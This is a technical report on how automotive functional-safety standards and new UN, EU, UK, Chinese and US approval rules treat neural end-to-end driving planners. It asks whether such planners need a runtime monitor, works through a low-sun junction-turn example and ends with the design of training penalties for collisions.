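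A veto may not be enough either. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that the standard tacitly assumes that switching a function off makes it safe. This holds for cruise control but not for a driverless car halfway across the oncoming lane, so the ASIL D side of the split also needs a safe way to finish or abandon the manoeuvre. Developers of driverless cars already duplicate computers and power supplies for this reason. But duplicate hardware is not a monitor, because two computers running the same network on the same glare-affected image will choose the same unsafe gap in traffic.

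ISO 26262 came closest to requiring a second check in its first edition, from 2011. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) reproduces a table of error-handling mechanisms in which "independent parallel redundancy" is highly recommended for software at ASIL D. That is the strongest grade available, but a developer can still justify using a different method.

### Eighty-three software methods

A planner that keeps its ASIL D rating has to meet Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 methods in the first edition. In theory, sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level, so nobody has to measure the software's error rate. This assumes that engineers can completely specify what the software should do and can read the resulting software.

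The code that loads a neural planner's weights and multiplies them by the input is conventional software, and developers can write and check it in the conventional way. The weights, which hold the learned behaviour, are the difficult part. For them, Salay and Czarnecki's categories divide roughly as follows.

| For learned weights | Methods, with their number |
|---|---|
| Developers can apply them | Unit tests (5), integration tests (5), tests of safety requirements in realistic settings (3) |
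| Developers can adapt them | Deriving test cases (8), architecture design, notation and verification (17), error detection and handling (10), unit design notation (4) |
| They have little or no meaning | Coding guidelines (8), unit design rules (10), unit verification such as code inspection (8), coverage measures (5) |

Back-to-back testing, a kind of unit test in which engineers run two versions of a program on the same inputs and compare the outputs, applies almost unchanged to a trained planner. Preparing a network for a car's processor rounds its numbers and simplifies its structure, so the deployed version may behave differently from the one the developers trained. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) compares the two versions of a small network that estimates the position of an electric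 motor's rotor. The paper limits the total error from these changes to the equivalent of one degree of rotor angle, or about 0.017 in the network's output. More than 95 percent of the differences were within 0.005. A planner's developer can compare paths in the same way, but the test shows only that the deployed network matches the trained one, including any faults it has.

Boundary tests need more adapting. If the turning car needs 5.5 seconds, a tester would try gaps of 5.4 and 5.6 seconds. In conventional code, one line probably compares the gap with a threshold, and these two tests are good evidence that the line is correct. A network has no such line, so it may wait correctly for a grey car at 5.4 seconds but pull out in front of a white van at the same distance and speed. The tester therefore has to vary everything else in the scene too.

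Code coverage shows how a method can become meaningless while still producing a perfect score. It measures how much of a program the tests have executed. A typical network performs the same multiplications on every image, so a single photograph of an empty car park may execute every line and achieve full coverage, with no information about low sun. Rules about variable names or jumps between lines of code have nothing to apply to in a table of weights. Inspection fails because no engineer can read 100 million weights and find the bad judgement. (Formal verification, which the standard groups with inspection, is an exception that researchers have adapted to networks.)

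Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the standard's methods still applies, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If engineers have a specification but can't interpret the software, 26 percent of the verification methods and 97 percent of the testing methods still apply. If they can interpret the software but have no specification, 50 percent of the verification methods and 52 percent of the testing methods do. An end-to-end planner has both problems. Engineers can write down the gap rule, but Salay and Czarnecki argue that nobody can completely specify how to recognise a pedestrian. They did not score the two problems together, but a method that applies despite both problems must also apply despite each one alone, so at most 26 percent of the verification methods and 52 percent of the testing methods would remain.

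A training set can't replace the missing specification, they add, because it covers only the examples it contains, while a specification covers every case of a certain kind. A developer could argue that the lost methods were never meant for networks, and *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) notes that the standard already exempts software that engineers build from models from some of its process requirements. But an exemption removes evidence without replacing it, and at ASIL D an assessor will want other evidence in its place.

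### Why the hardware targets do not help

As Scholz and colleagues explain, ISO 26262 sets numerical limits on failure rates only for hardware, and prescribes development and verification methods for software. The usual ASIL D target of fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours is ten times stricter than the illustrative limit of one fatal collision in 10 million hours, but it covers random hardware failures and so doesn't apply to the planner's software.

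The distinction has a physical basis. Chips fail because they wear out or because radiation flips a bit, and two identical chips rarely fail at the same time, so engineers can measure the failure rate across many chips and rely on a spare. A learned error follows from the input, so every car with the same weights will misjudge the same image washed out by glare in the same way, and a spare copy will make the same error.

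A planner still has a failure rate, but the rate depends on where the car drives. Suppose a network causes a fatal collision in one of every million turns into low sun, and nowhere else. If the car turns once an hour in a city where 5 percent of turns face low sun, it will have one fatal collision every 20 million hours on average, which meets the limit. In a city where 20 percent of turns face low sun, the same network will have one every 5 million hours, which does not meet the limit.

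Part 8 of the standard also lets a developer use a component's field history to argue that it is "proven in use." This argument may work for a braking controller unchanged for ten years, but much less well for a planner that changes with every release.

A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation. ISO's entry for *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* lists a twelve-week ballot on the draft starting 14 October 2026. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the testing and certification company UL Solutions expected publication in 2027, with Part 6 tailored to machine learning, new guidelines on training data, and more on systems that must keep working after a fault. Those expectations predate the draft. If the published edition includes the tailoring, developers of ASIL D planners will have an official list of substitutes for the methods that no longer work, which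 would weaken the standard's incentive to add a monitor.

### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

In the turn example, the car pulls out even though nothing malfunctions. The public scope of ISO 26262 excludes "the nominal performance" of systems, so much of what can go wrong with a planner falls under ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which are limits in a system that works as designed, and the triggering conditions that expose them. Here the insufficiency is poor speed estimation in glare, and the trigger is low sun. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Once testers discover the low-sun turn, it becomes a known hazardous scenario. The developer can retrain the planner, add a sensor or forbid such turns at certain times of day, then test again to show that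 the hazard is under control.

Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder, since nobody can write a test for them. The developer has to keep exploring until new hazards turn up rarely enough to support a claim that few remain. A simple monitor helps most with these scenarios, such as the overturned fairground ride. ISO 21448 doesn't require a monitor, but a developer without one has to find more of the unknown hazards before release.

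Some risk always remains, so the developer must justify accepting it. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles for this:

- The system is at least as good overall as what it replaces (known by the French acronym GAMAB).
- Its benefits outweigh the new risks it brings (positive risk balance).
- The risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).
- The system adds very little to the lowest natural death rate in the population (minimum endogenous mortality).

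Two developers could follow ISO 21448 properly and still disagree on whether a planner needs a monitor, because they chose different risk acceptance principles. Under positive risk balance, a planner that is clearly safer than human drivers may pass without one. Under ALARP, the same record may not be enough, because the developer would also have to show that a monitor was impractical or cost far too much for the risk it removed.

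Engineers next divide the overall criterion among classes of scenario. Suppose the car makes one turn per hour, 5 percent of its turns face low sun, and these turns receive 5 percent of the allowance of one fatal collision in 10 million hours. The planner may then make one fatal error in 10 million low-sun turns. Demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence takes about 30 million such turns without a fatal error. A car would need 600 million hours of ordinary driving to encounter them, so the developer has to run most of them in simulation.

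### When a QM component causes a hazard

ISO 21448 also limits what a developer gains from decomposition. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm argue that engineers often wrongly treat a QM rating as proof that a component does not affect safety. Their example is a hands-off driver-assistance feature for motorways. A neural network processes the sensor data and helps decide whether the road is within the feature's ODD. If the network wrongly accepts an unsuitable road, the feature switches on and the driver lets go of the wheel when the car needs steering.

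The team rated this event QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, they rated it a hazard with severity 2 and controllability 2, which meant further assessment of the remaining risk. They traced one possible cause to a flaw in what the network had learned. To address it, they proposed requiring diverse ways of sensing whether the car is within its ODD.

This is a constructed case in which the remaining risk is assumed to exceed the acceptable level. By the paper's own conversion table, severity 2 and controllability 2 give QM only if the situation is fairly rare; at the highest exposure the result is ASIL B. The argument still holds, because it needs only one example of a component that works as designed, carries no ASIL and can still contribute to a crash. A planner that drops to QM because an ASIL D monitor checks it is in a similar position. It no longer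 needs the ASIL D software methods, but the developer still has to analyse its bad decisions under ISO 21448, including those that make the monitor brake hard in traffic.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the argument for each project

When ISO 21448 was still in preparation, Salay and Czarnecki observed that it covered performance limits at the level of the vehicle and its design concept but gave no requirements for developing the software itself. ISO 26262 had such requirements, but many didn't fit machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is meant to fill that gap by adapting ISO 26262 for malfunctions in AI systems and extending ISO 21448 for their insufficiencies.

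The document sets no detailed requirements for how to reach an acceptable risk. Its introduction explains that AI varies too much and changes too fast for them, so each project has to make its own assurance argument. The document applies both to AI that performs a driving function and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so a developer who adds a second neural network as a monitor has another learned component to justify. A monitor made entirely of rules does not need this justification, because the definition of AI models quoted in *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) includes only those not "completely defined by human knowledge".

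ISO/PAS 8800 traces errors back to their causes in development. In the turn example, too few low-sun training images left the AI with poor robustness to glare, so it underestimated speed and made a bad decision. To prevent such errors, the developer works backward through these causes, setting requirements first for the AI and then for its data.

Suppose the planner turns whenever it estimates a gap of at least 5.5 seconds. The oncoming car is 70 metres away, so the planner will turn if it estimates the car's speed at 45.8 km/h or less. The true speed is 50 km/h, so an underestimate of a little over 8 percent is enough to make it turn when the gap is too short. If the car were 5.4 seconds away, an underestimate of 2 percent would be enough. No camera will be that accurate in glare. But if the planner has learned to wait for an estimated gap of 7 seconds, it can underestimate the speed by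 up to 21 percent and still actually have 5.5 seconds. The developer can then write a testable requirement that the planner never underestimate an oncoming car's speed by more than 20 percent in low sun, and a data requirement for enough low-sun scenes to meet it. The drawback is that the car waits longer at junctions.

Scholz and colleagues worked out their motor network's tolerance in much the same way. They simulated how errors in the rotor angle affected the motor's speed and used the results to set a limit of 3 degrees. Under most of the disturbances they tried, over 95 percent of the network's predictions stayed within that limit. That may be good enough for a control loop that corrects itself many times a second, but a planner that commits to a turn has fewer chances to recover.

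The calculation above is simple because it covers one junction and one kind of error. The method is harder to apply to an end-to-end planner, which may never produce a speed estimate that anyone can check. Nolte and colleagues identify a related weakness in ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that engineers have already analysed the safety of the whole vehicle and requires them to trace AI requirements back to that analysis, but gives no specific method for doing so.

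Planners that learn by trial and error fit the document even less well. Its chapter on AI safety requirements and the sample argument in ISO's August 2024 draft both concentrate on supervised learning, in which developers give the network correct answers to copy. A self-play planner has no such dataset, so its developer would have to treat the simulator, its traffic mix and the safety penalty as the data, and justify each of them. ISO also states that the document does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

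The draft's annex of examples lists monitoring of the environment as one option alongside redundant architectures and training measures, such as robust learning and calibrating the network's confidence in its own outputs. A developer could use only the training measures and argue that they are enough. The chapter on operation is less flexible and sets general requirements as well as giving guidance. It covers technical safety measures in the vehicle, collecting field data, re-evaluating the safety argument and approving retrained models. Collecting data from the fleet would meet part of these requirements without giving a monitor a veto over the planner.

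Scholz and colleagues take the stricter view that some weaknesses "can only be fully addressed during operation", and they recommend monitoring the AI component, the system around it and the vehicle. They tested four detectors that flag inputs unlike the training data, but none worked for every kind of disturbance, and for several kinds none met their criteria. A developer may therefore gain little by replacing a check on the planner's path with a detector on its inputs.

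ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026 but lists two preliminary projects for a successor as abandoned, so firmer rules from this source are unlikely soon.

### ISO/TS 5083, UL 4600 and ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, is the ISO document closest to what the planner does. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems from design through testing and after deployment, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. ISO describes it as guidance for achieving and demonstrating safety, so a developer can follow it with or without a monitor. It exempts systems already in operation or development when it was published in April 2025. By December 2025, ISO had also marked it for revision.

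UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers autonomous products that have no human supervisor. Its main author was Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon. The standard requires a safety case and lists many topics that the case must cover, including machine learning. It prescribes neither an architecture nor a pass mark, so a planner without a monitor can conform if its developer explains in the safety case what limits the harm when the network is wrong. Of the six standards, UL 4600 is the easiest for such a planner to satisfy on paper, and it leaves the most to the assessor's judgement.

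ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report for all industries, and like ISO 26262 it gives developers a reason to add a monitor. It classifies AI by how a system uses it and by how well existing safety methods fit the technology. A neural network that makes the safety decision itself belongs to the most demanding usage level. The level is lower if a separate safety function makes the decision and the network can only cause that function to act more often, a description that fits a planner behind a monitor fairly well. In the technology classification, Class I covers AI for which existing standards are enough. A large neural planner would fall outside it, for the reasons that Salay and Czarnecki found in ISO 26262. A technical report can't impose requirements, but the planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain some. The automotive document, ISO/PAS 8800, uses TR 5469's patterns for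 redundant architectures but omits its usage levels, so a car developer who follows only ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't have this incentive to add a monitor.

### Two routes in aviation

Aviation has separate documents for trusting a learned component and for containing one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed "learning assurance", under which an applicant shows that the data, the training process and the resulting model meet their requirements, and that the model performs well on inputs it has not seen. This is the aviation counterpart of certifying a planner on its training. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes run-time assurance, which works much like Simplex.

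An applicant can combine the two, but separating them shows which claim each piece of evidence supports. The separation also reflects aviation's caution about relying on learning alone. EASA's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists a human or works alongside one, but not systems that act without human oversight. It also leaves reinforcement learning for later. A driverless car whose planner was trained by reinforcement learning and has no monitor would be outside that guidance on both counts.

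## What approval authorities require

Those standards have no legal force of their own, so governments decide whether a planner may drive without a monitor. On 24 June 2026 WP.29, the UN forum where governments agree on vehicle rules, approved the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles.

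The rules come as two texts because governments have two treaties on vehicle regulation. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes countries outside that system, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and China, which approves vehicles under its own national rules. The EU, Japan and the UK belong to both agreements. The drafters aimed for the same technical requirements in each text, so the two differ mainly in what happens after adoption.

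### What is in force

Legally, No. 185 is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) formally notified members of the 1958 agreement of it on 30 July, and they have six months from then to object. If more than one-fifth object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it counts as adopted and enters into force when the six months end, at the end of January 2027. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) also gives January 2027 as the date. A member that objects, or that gives notice that it will not apply the regulation yet, is not bound by it even if it takes effect for the others. Until the regulation takes effect, no authority can grant an approval under it.

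GTR No. 26 is final, but it binds no manufacturer directly. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reproduces the report of the June session, at which twelve parties, including the US, China and the EU, voted for it, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a party is then expected to start its national process for adopting some or all of the text and, if it concludes that it cannot, to tell WP.29 why in writing. An American developer whose planner meets every paragraph of the GTR therefore gains no legal status in the United States yet.

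### Four duties and few pass marks

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposed GTR gives the manufacturer four main duties:

- It must run a safety management system, the procedures by which the company finds hazards, decides who may accept a risk, and controls changes.
- It must test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.
- It must write a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the whole driving task.
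- It must monitor the vehicles after launch and report what it finds.

In March, Japan's delegate, who co-chairs the group that drafted both texts, told WP.29 that they depend more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, likewise notes that the draft sets no single bright-line measure of performance. A late amendment made the detailed track-test paragraphs apply only when someone conducts or requires a confirmatory test.

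A safety case suits a trained planner in that it can combine simulation, road data and proofs. A fixed test, such as ten unprotected turns on a dry track, would show almost nothing about a fatal error rate of one in 10 million turns, and a developer could train the planner to pass it. But nobody knows beforehand how much evidence a safety case will need. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies in the US, complained that the January draft had no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation and so risked an open-ended duty to test. For a planner without a monitor, the amount of road testing required could vary widely. An authority that wants direct statistical proof of the illustrative limit would ask for 30 million error-free hours, while one that accepts simulation for most of the proof might ask for a small fraction of that on the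 road.

One country's engineers could decide, for most of the countries that apply No. 185, that a particular safety case is acceptable without a runtime monitor. This is because members of the 1958 agreement do not normally repeat an assessment that another member has made. In January, Switzerland asked whether a draft paragraph on the competences of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that merely receive an approval. The UK's delegate answered that it would apply only to the authority that grants one.

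### A competent and careful driver

The closest thing to a pass mark is a comparison with a human driver. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the central principle of the January draft is that the system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that this standard has no defined baseline and no method for showing that a system meets it. The objection matters in practice, because the choice of baseline can decide the result. The average American driver is involved in one death in about 2.9 million hours. If a competent and careful driver causes half as many, the figure becomes one in 5.9 million hours, and a planner at the illustrative limit of one in 10 million is still 1.7 times better. If such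 a driver causes a quarter as many, the figure is one in 11.8 million hours and the same planner falls short. (Both fractions are invented, and the comparison still mixes deaths with collisions.)

A developer could also compare scene by scene, asking whether a competent and careful driver would have avoided a particular collision. In the unprotected turn, such a driver would surely have avoided it by waiting, being unable to judge the oncoming car's speed against the sun. The planner would therefore fail that scene even if its overall record were excellent. Under wording proposed for the official guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they define and apply the concept of a competent and careful driver. They could combine approaches, and no single approach would be presumed better.

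Some paragraphs of the January draft set absolute requirements, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". Read literally, this conflicts with any safety case built on a failure rate, because a developer who claims a rate above zero admits that the system will break the rule. The Alliance asked NHTSA to replace such wording in any American version with a test of unreasonable risk, arguing that an absolute ban ignores the limits of any driving system, such as obscured sensors. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but it would be a poor defence of the low-sun turn, because the developer can predict low sun every day.

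### Redundancy, diversity and the missing monitor

The June 2026 amendments to the GTR, which WP.29 adopted with it, come closest to addressing a second check. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, paragraph 5.3.1.16 now covers how an automated driving feature responds to failures, "including fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems, or removal of automated driving functions". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), a parallel list of late changes to No. 185, covers fallback and data recording but does not mention redundancy.

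The word "or" suggests that the paragraph lists alternatives, so a manufacturer could describe a duplicate computer, a second system of a different design, or a car that stops driving itself. None of these summaries makes a runtime monitor of the planner a condition of approval. However, a short summary can easily leave out whether a manufacturer must install redundancy or only describe it, so a developer should rely on the wording of the regulation.

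In any case, the paragraph covers failures, and no part failed in the turn. The misjudged gap falls under the rules on driving behaviour and the safety case as a whole. Under both, an assessor would have to ask what catches a bad decision, and a developer without a monitor would have to answer that training has made such decisions rare enough.

The fallback rules help just as little, because a misjudged gap does not trigger a stop, even under a proposed correction to the guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that SAE International proposed correcting a passage that seemed to allow some features a lower standard when they come to a stop. Under SAE's wording, a feature must aim for a safe and lawful stopping place after leaving its ODD, whether or not it relies on a person to take over.

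One of the June changes could at least help investigators. It makes image recording mandatory from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. In the turn, the oncoming car arrives about five seconds after the planner decides to go. If the impact triggers the recording, it will include the decision and about two seconds of the dazzled view that led to it.

### The debate on end-to-end systems

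Governments have started to discuss whether these rules work for a planner that is one large network. Japan collected views from governments and industry under five headings: explainability and root cause analysis, safety assurance and unknown scenarios, training data and retraining, whether existing rules fit, and other matters, including technology neutrality. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they agreed that the framework of No. 185 generally applies to end-to-end systems, that regulators should not treat such systems as a special case, and that explainability and root cause analysis are important.

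The first two points help a developer without a monitor. An authority that follows them will not refuse a planner, or require a monitor, just because the planner is end-to-end. But equal treatment also means that the authority will make no allowance for a developer that cannot explain why its car crashed.

If the low-sun turn ends in a collision, the authority will want to know the cause. In a system with separate perception, engineers can compare the logged estimate of the other car's speed, 40 km/h, with the true speed of 50 km/h, and the difference largely explains the collision. An end-to-end network may contain no such estimate. Engineers can instead replay the recorded scene in simulation with the glare removed, which doesn't require interpreting the network. If the planner now waits, and removing glare has the same effect with other cars at other junctions, glare is probably the cause.

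Fixing the fault is harder. Retraining on more low-sun scenes changes the weights the planner uses for every other decision, so the developer has to check that it has not become worse at something else. With a monitor, engineers could require a longer gap for turns into the sun and leave the planner unchanged. Japan wants to explore explainability as a foundation for both root cause analysis and corrective action, but without a monitor, a good explanation of the crash identifies the cause without providing a fix.

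Japan proposes to move to the second step of a three-step plan and discuss what regulators should do, which could mean amending No. 185 or only revising the guidance. The UN group responsible for the rules meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its agenda includes end-to-end systems, SOTIF and assessments against the competent and careful driver. Binding changes will take longer, as a request to extend the group's work includes plans for at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs). A separate UN working group on AI in vehicles scheduled its sixth session for February 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and Japan's summary lists coordination with that group as an open matter.

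The guidance may therefore matter more than the regulation for the next two years. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft meant to tell manufacturers and authorities what evidence to expect, with further restructuring planned before the September session. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against taking them as definitive validation of the technology.

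### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Ahead of the UN, the EU allowed type approval of fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current consolidated text dates from 24 March 2026. The regulation combines performance requirements and tests with documents from the manufacturer. According to a recital in the original text on EUR-Lex, these systems are so complex that the manufacturer must also demonstrate that the system is free of unreasonable risk to occupants and other road users, in the relevant scenarios and over its lifetime.

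The 2022 text went further than the UN rules by suggesting a number. A footnote gave 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for launching such a system, but let manufacturers use other measures if they could justify them. The suggested rate equals one death in 10 million hours, almost the same as the illustrative limit. The criterion covers the whole system, so deaths caused by hardware faults would count toward it as well as those caused by the planner. Approval does not settle where a driverless car may operate, because member states keep their powers over traffic.

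The EU's AI Act mostly affects neural planners in cars indirectly. It treats many AI safety components as high-risk, but it does not apply its high-risk requirements directly to products under the vehicle type-approval laws. Instead, it requires the Commission to take those requirements into account when writing new vehicle rules. They include data quality, robustness and human oversight. Human oversight would be the hardest to carry over, since no person outside the car can usefully oversee a turn that lasts five seconds. The Commission could accept remote assistance and the power to withdraw a fleet as oversight, or it could require an automatic check in place of a human.

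Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates type approval, which covers whether the manufacturer has built the vehicle properly, from a new authorisation, which covers whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The safety principles under the Act must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a journey with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator. The Act prescribes no design for the planner, so whoever assesses the application decides whether it needs a runtime monitor. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027 and to permit pilot passenger services earlier.

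### China

China helped draft the GTR and is adding its own requirements. In January its delegate told the UN working party that the corresponding national regulation builds on the draft GTR but has additional and more detailed provisions. In June the industry ministry said it was speeding up work on mandatory national standards, according to *КМГ*, a Chinese state media report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The standards will set more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems and stricter rules on training and informing users, to prevent misuse.

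China's central standard is GB 44721:2026. The GB prefix means it is mandatory, whereas a 2024 document with the same number was voluntary. If the standard adds test scenarios with pass marks, approval could be easier for a planner without a monitor, because the developer will know what to train for. Added design requirements could make approval harder by limiting the developer's freedom to argue that training is enough. Either way, a safety case written for No. 185 would probably need extra evidence for China.

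### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal standards, none of which tests whether a planner judges gaps in traffic correctly. NHTSA has been studying how to adapt these standards, and describes research that examined 81 of them to see how they could apply to new vehicle designs. That work deals with obstacles such as standards that assume a conventional vehicle, and does not create a driving test for the planner.

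The GTR fits this system poorly. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that US law requires federal standards to be objective and measurable, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether its vehicles comply. A speed or a stopping distance meets that condition, but whether a safety case is sound depends on the reader's judgment. The Alliance supported the GTR, but it also argues that rules about a company's internal processes do not establish a minimum level of safety. It suggests that NHTSA separate the parts of the GTR that could become safety standards from those that belong in other regulations, such as duties to document and report. Any US version would first have to go through public notice and comment.

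Federal control therefore comes mostly after launch. NHTSA collects crash reports and has proposed to continue doing so in a streamlined form (NHTSA, 2026). It can also investigate and order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, even when the vehicle meets every standard. Because all the cars in a fleet can run the same network, one recall can correct the fault across the fleet.

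The evidence for a recall comes from failures on the road. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day covers 3.65 million hours a year. If the planner is ten times worse than the illustrative limit, that fleet would have three or four fatal at-fault collisions in its first year. At the limit, the fleet would have one about every 2.7 years. Near misses and minor crashes could give an earlier warning if they have the same causes as the fatal ones.

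States fill some of the gap. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, and the state's Public Utilities Commission authorises companies to carry passengers. A developer therefore needs approval from a California official before it removes the driver, even though no federal official has judged the planner. California also requires a communication link between a driverless test car and a remote operator, but as in the turn example, such a link is too slow to veto a path. If Congress or NHTSA turns the GTR into federal law, its relationship to these permits will have to be settled, and the Alliance has asked for an analysis of when federal rules would override state ones.

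### Why supervised approvals are no precedent

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which runs on an end-to-end network. The system is driver assistance, so the person at the wheel serves as its monitor, as in Wayve's supervised cars. The approval therefore does not show that a European regulator has accepted a neural planner on the basis of its training.

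The UN rules on driver assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, require the driver to supervise both the system and the surroundings. Only an automated driving system (ADS) may let the driver disengage.

A fleet's record under supervision measures the planner and its safety drivers together, so a good record does not show that the planner is safe by itself. Suppose one planner makes a potentially fatal error every 1,000 hours, and its alert drivers miss 1 error in 1,000. Another makes such an error every 100,000 hours, but its drivers have come to trust it and miss 1 in 10. Both fleets have one fatal collision per million hours. Without drivers, the first planner would have one every 1,000 hours and the second one every 100,000, and both rates are far higher than one in 10 million hours.

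Developers can recover some of this information by counting the drivers' interventions and replaying each one in simulation. The count is imperfect, partly because low sun can mislead a camera and dazzle the driver at the same time. But it measures the planner much more directly than the collision record does, and a developer who later applies for driverless approval would need to supply it.

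## Turning a safety requirement into a training penalty

A developer who relies on training has to convert each safety requirement into a number that a training algorithm can raise or lower. For a requirement such as "do not cause a collision when turning", counting collisions is not enough, because a simulator can detect a collision but not who caused it, and a turn that forces an oncoming driver to brake hard is unsafe even if the cars never touch. The developer first needs a rule that a computer can check throughout the turn, and then has to decide how large the penalty for breaking it should be.

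### From words to a rule

Mobileye's responsibility-sensitive safety rules define fault partly through distance. A following car is at fault in a rear-end collision if it was closer than it needed to be for a reasonable worst case, in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can while the follower speeds up during its reaction time and then brakes only moderately. The minimum distance is

d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B),

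or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the follower's speed, v₂ the speed of the car ahead, t the follower's reaction time and a its greatest acceleration during that time. The follower brakes at b or harder, and the car ahead brakes no harder than B.

Take two cars at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a reaction time of half a second, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared:

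6.95 + 0.25 + 18.5 − 12.1 ≈ 13.6 metres.

As long as both cars stay within these limits, the follower cannot hit the car ahead. But if engineers assume that the car ahead brakes no harder than 6 m/s², the required distance falls to 9.6 metres, so the guarantee depends heavily on the limits they choose. A monitor can check this distance on the road. During training, the algorithm penalises the planner when it follows more closely than the required distance.

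The rules for crossing traffic also use right of way, but a simpler rule is enough for the unprotected turn example. The margin is the time the oncoming car needs to reach the junction minus the time the turning car needs to clear it. The rule requires a margin of at least 1.5 seconds, which gives the 7-second gap from the ISO/PAS 8800 example. In the low-sun turn, the true margin is about −0.5 seconds and the planner's perceived margin is 0.8 seconds. Both are below 1.5 seconds, so a planner that had learned the rule would still wait.

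The simulator has access to the oncoming car's true speed, so it can score the turn by the true margin while giving the planner only the image degraded by glare. A planner trained on these scores can learn to allow for its own errors.

Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about how quantities change over time, and it gives a score as well as a pass or fail result. For the rule "at every moment in the oncoming lane, the margin is at least 1.5 seconds", the score at each moment is the margin minus 1.5. Because the rule must hold at every moment, the turn's score is the lowest of these values. The low-sun turn scores −2.0, and a turn into an 8-second gap scores +1.0. A plain collision flag would give the same value to a turn that missed the required margin by 0.1 seconds and one that missed it by 2 seconds. A weakness of the score as a training signal is that it depends only on the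 worst moment, so improving the rest of the turn does not raise it.

### A fixed price for collisions

The simplest way to train on a rule is to subtract a fixed number of points whenever the planner breaks it. Training then maximises

E[R] − λE[C],

where R is the reward for progress, C the number of collisions, λ the price of one collision, and E the average over many drives.

Suppose the training objective deducts 5 points for waiting at the junction and 1,000 for a collision. If the collision risk of turning now is p, turning loses 1,000p points on average, so the best planner turns whenever p is below 0.5 percent. Even a planner that has learned this objective perfectly will therefore make turns with a collision risk of almost 1 in 200.

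Bradley Knox and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a test of other people's reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They take three outcomes, from worst to best (A, B and C), and find the probability p at which a planner would be indifferent between B for certain and a gamble on the other two:

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A),

where G is the total reward of each outcome. They then convert p into kilometres per collision and compare it with the risk that people would accept. The test revealed problems in two published reward functions that had passed a simpler one.

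The same calculation works on newer rewards. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives a planner 0.5 points for reaching its goal and subtracts 3.5 for a collision. On those two terms alone, driving scores higher on average than standing still as long as the collision risk is below 12.5 percent per trip. The simulator's other reward terms would shift that threshold, but probably not to a risk a passenger would accept.

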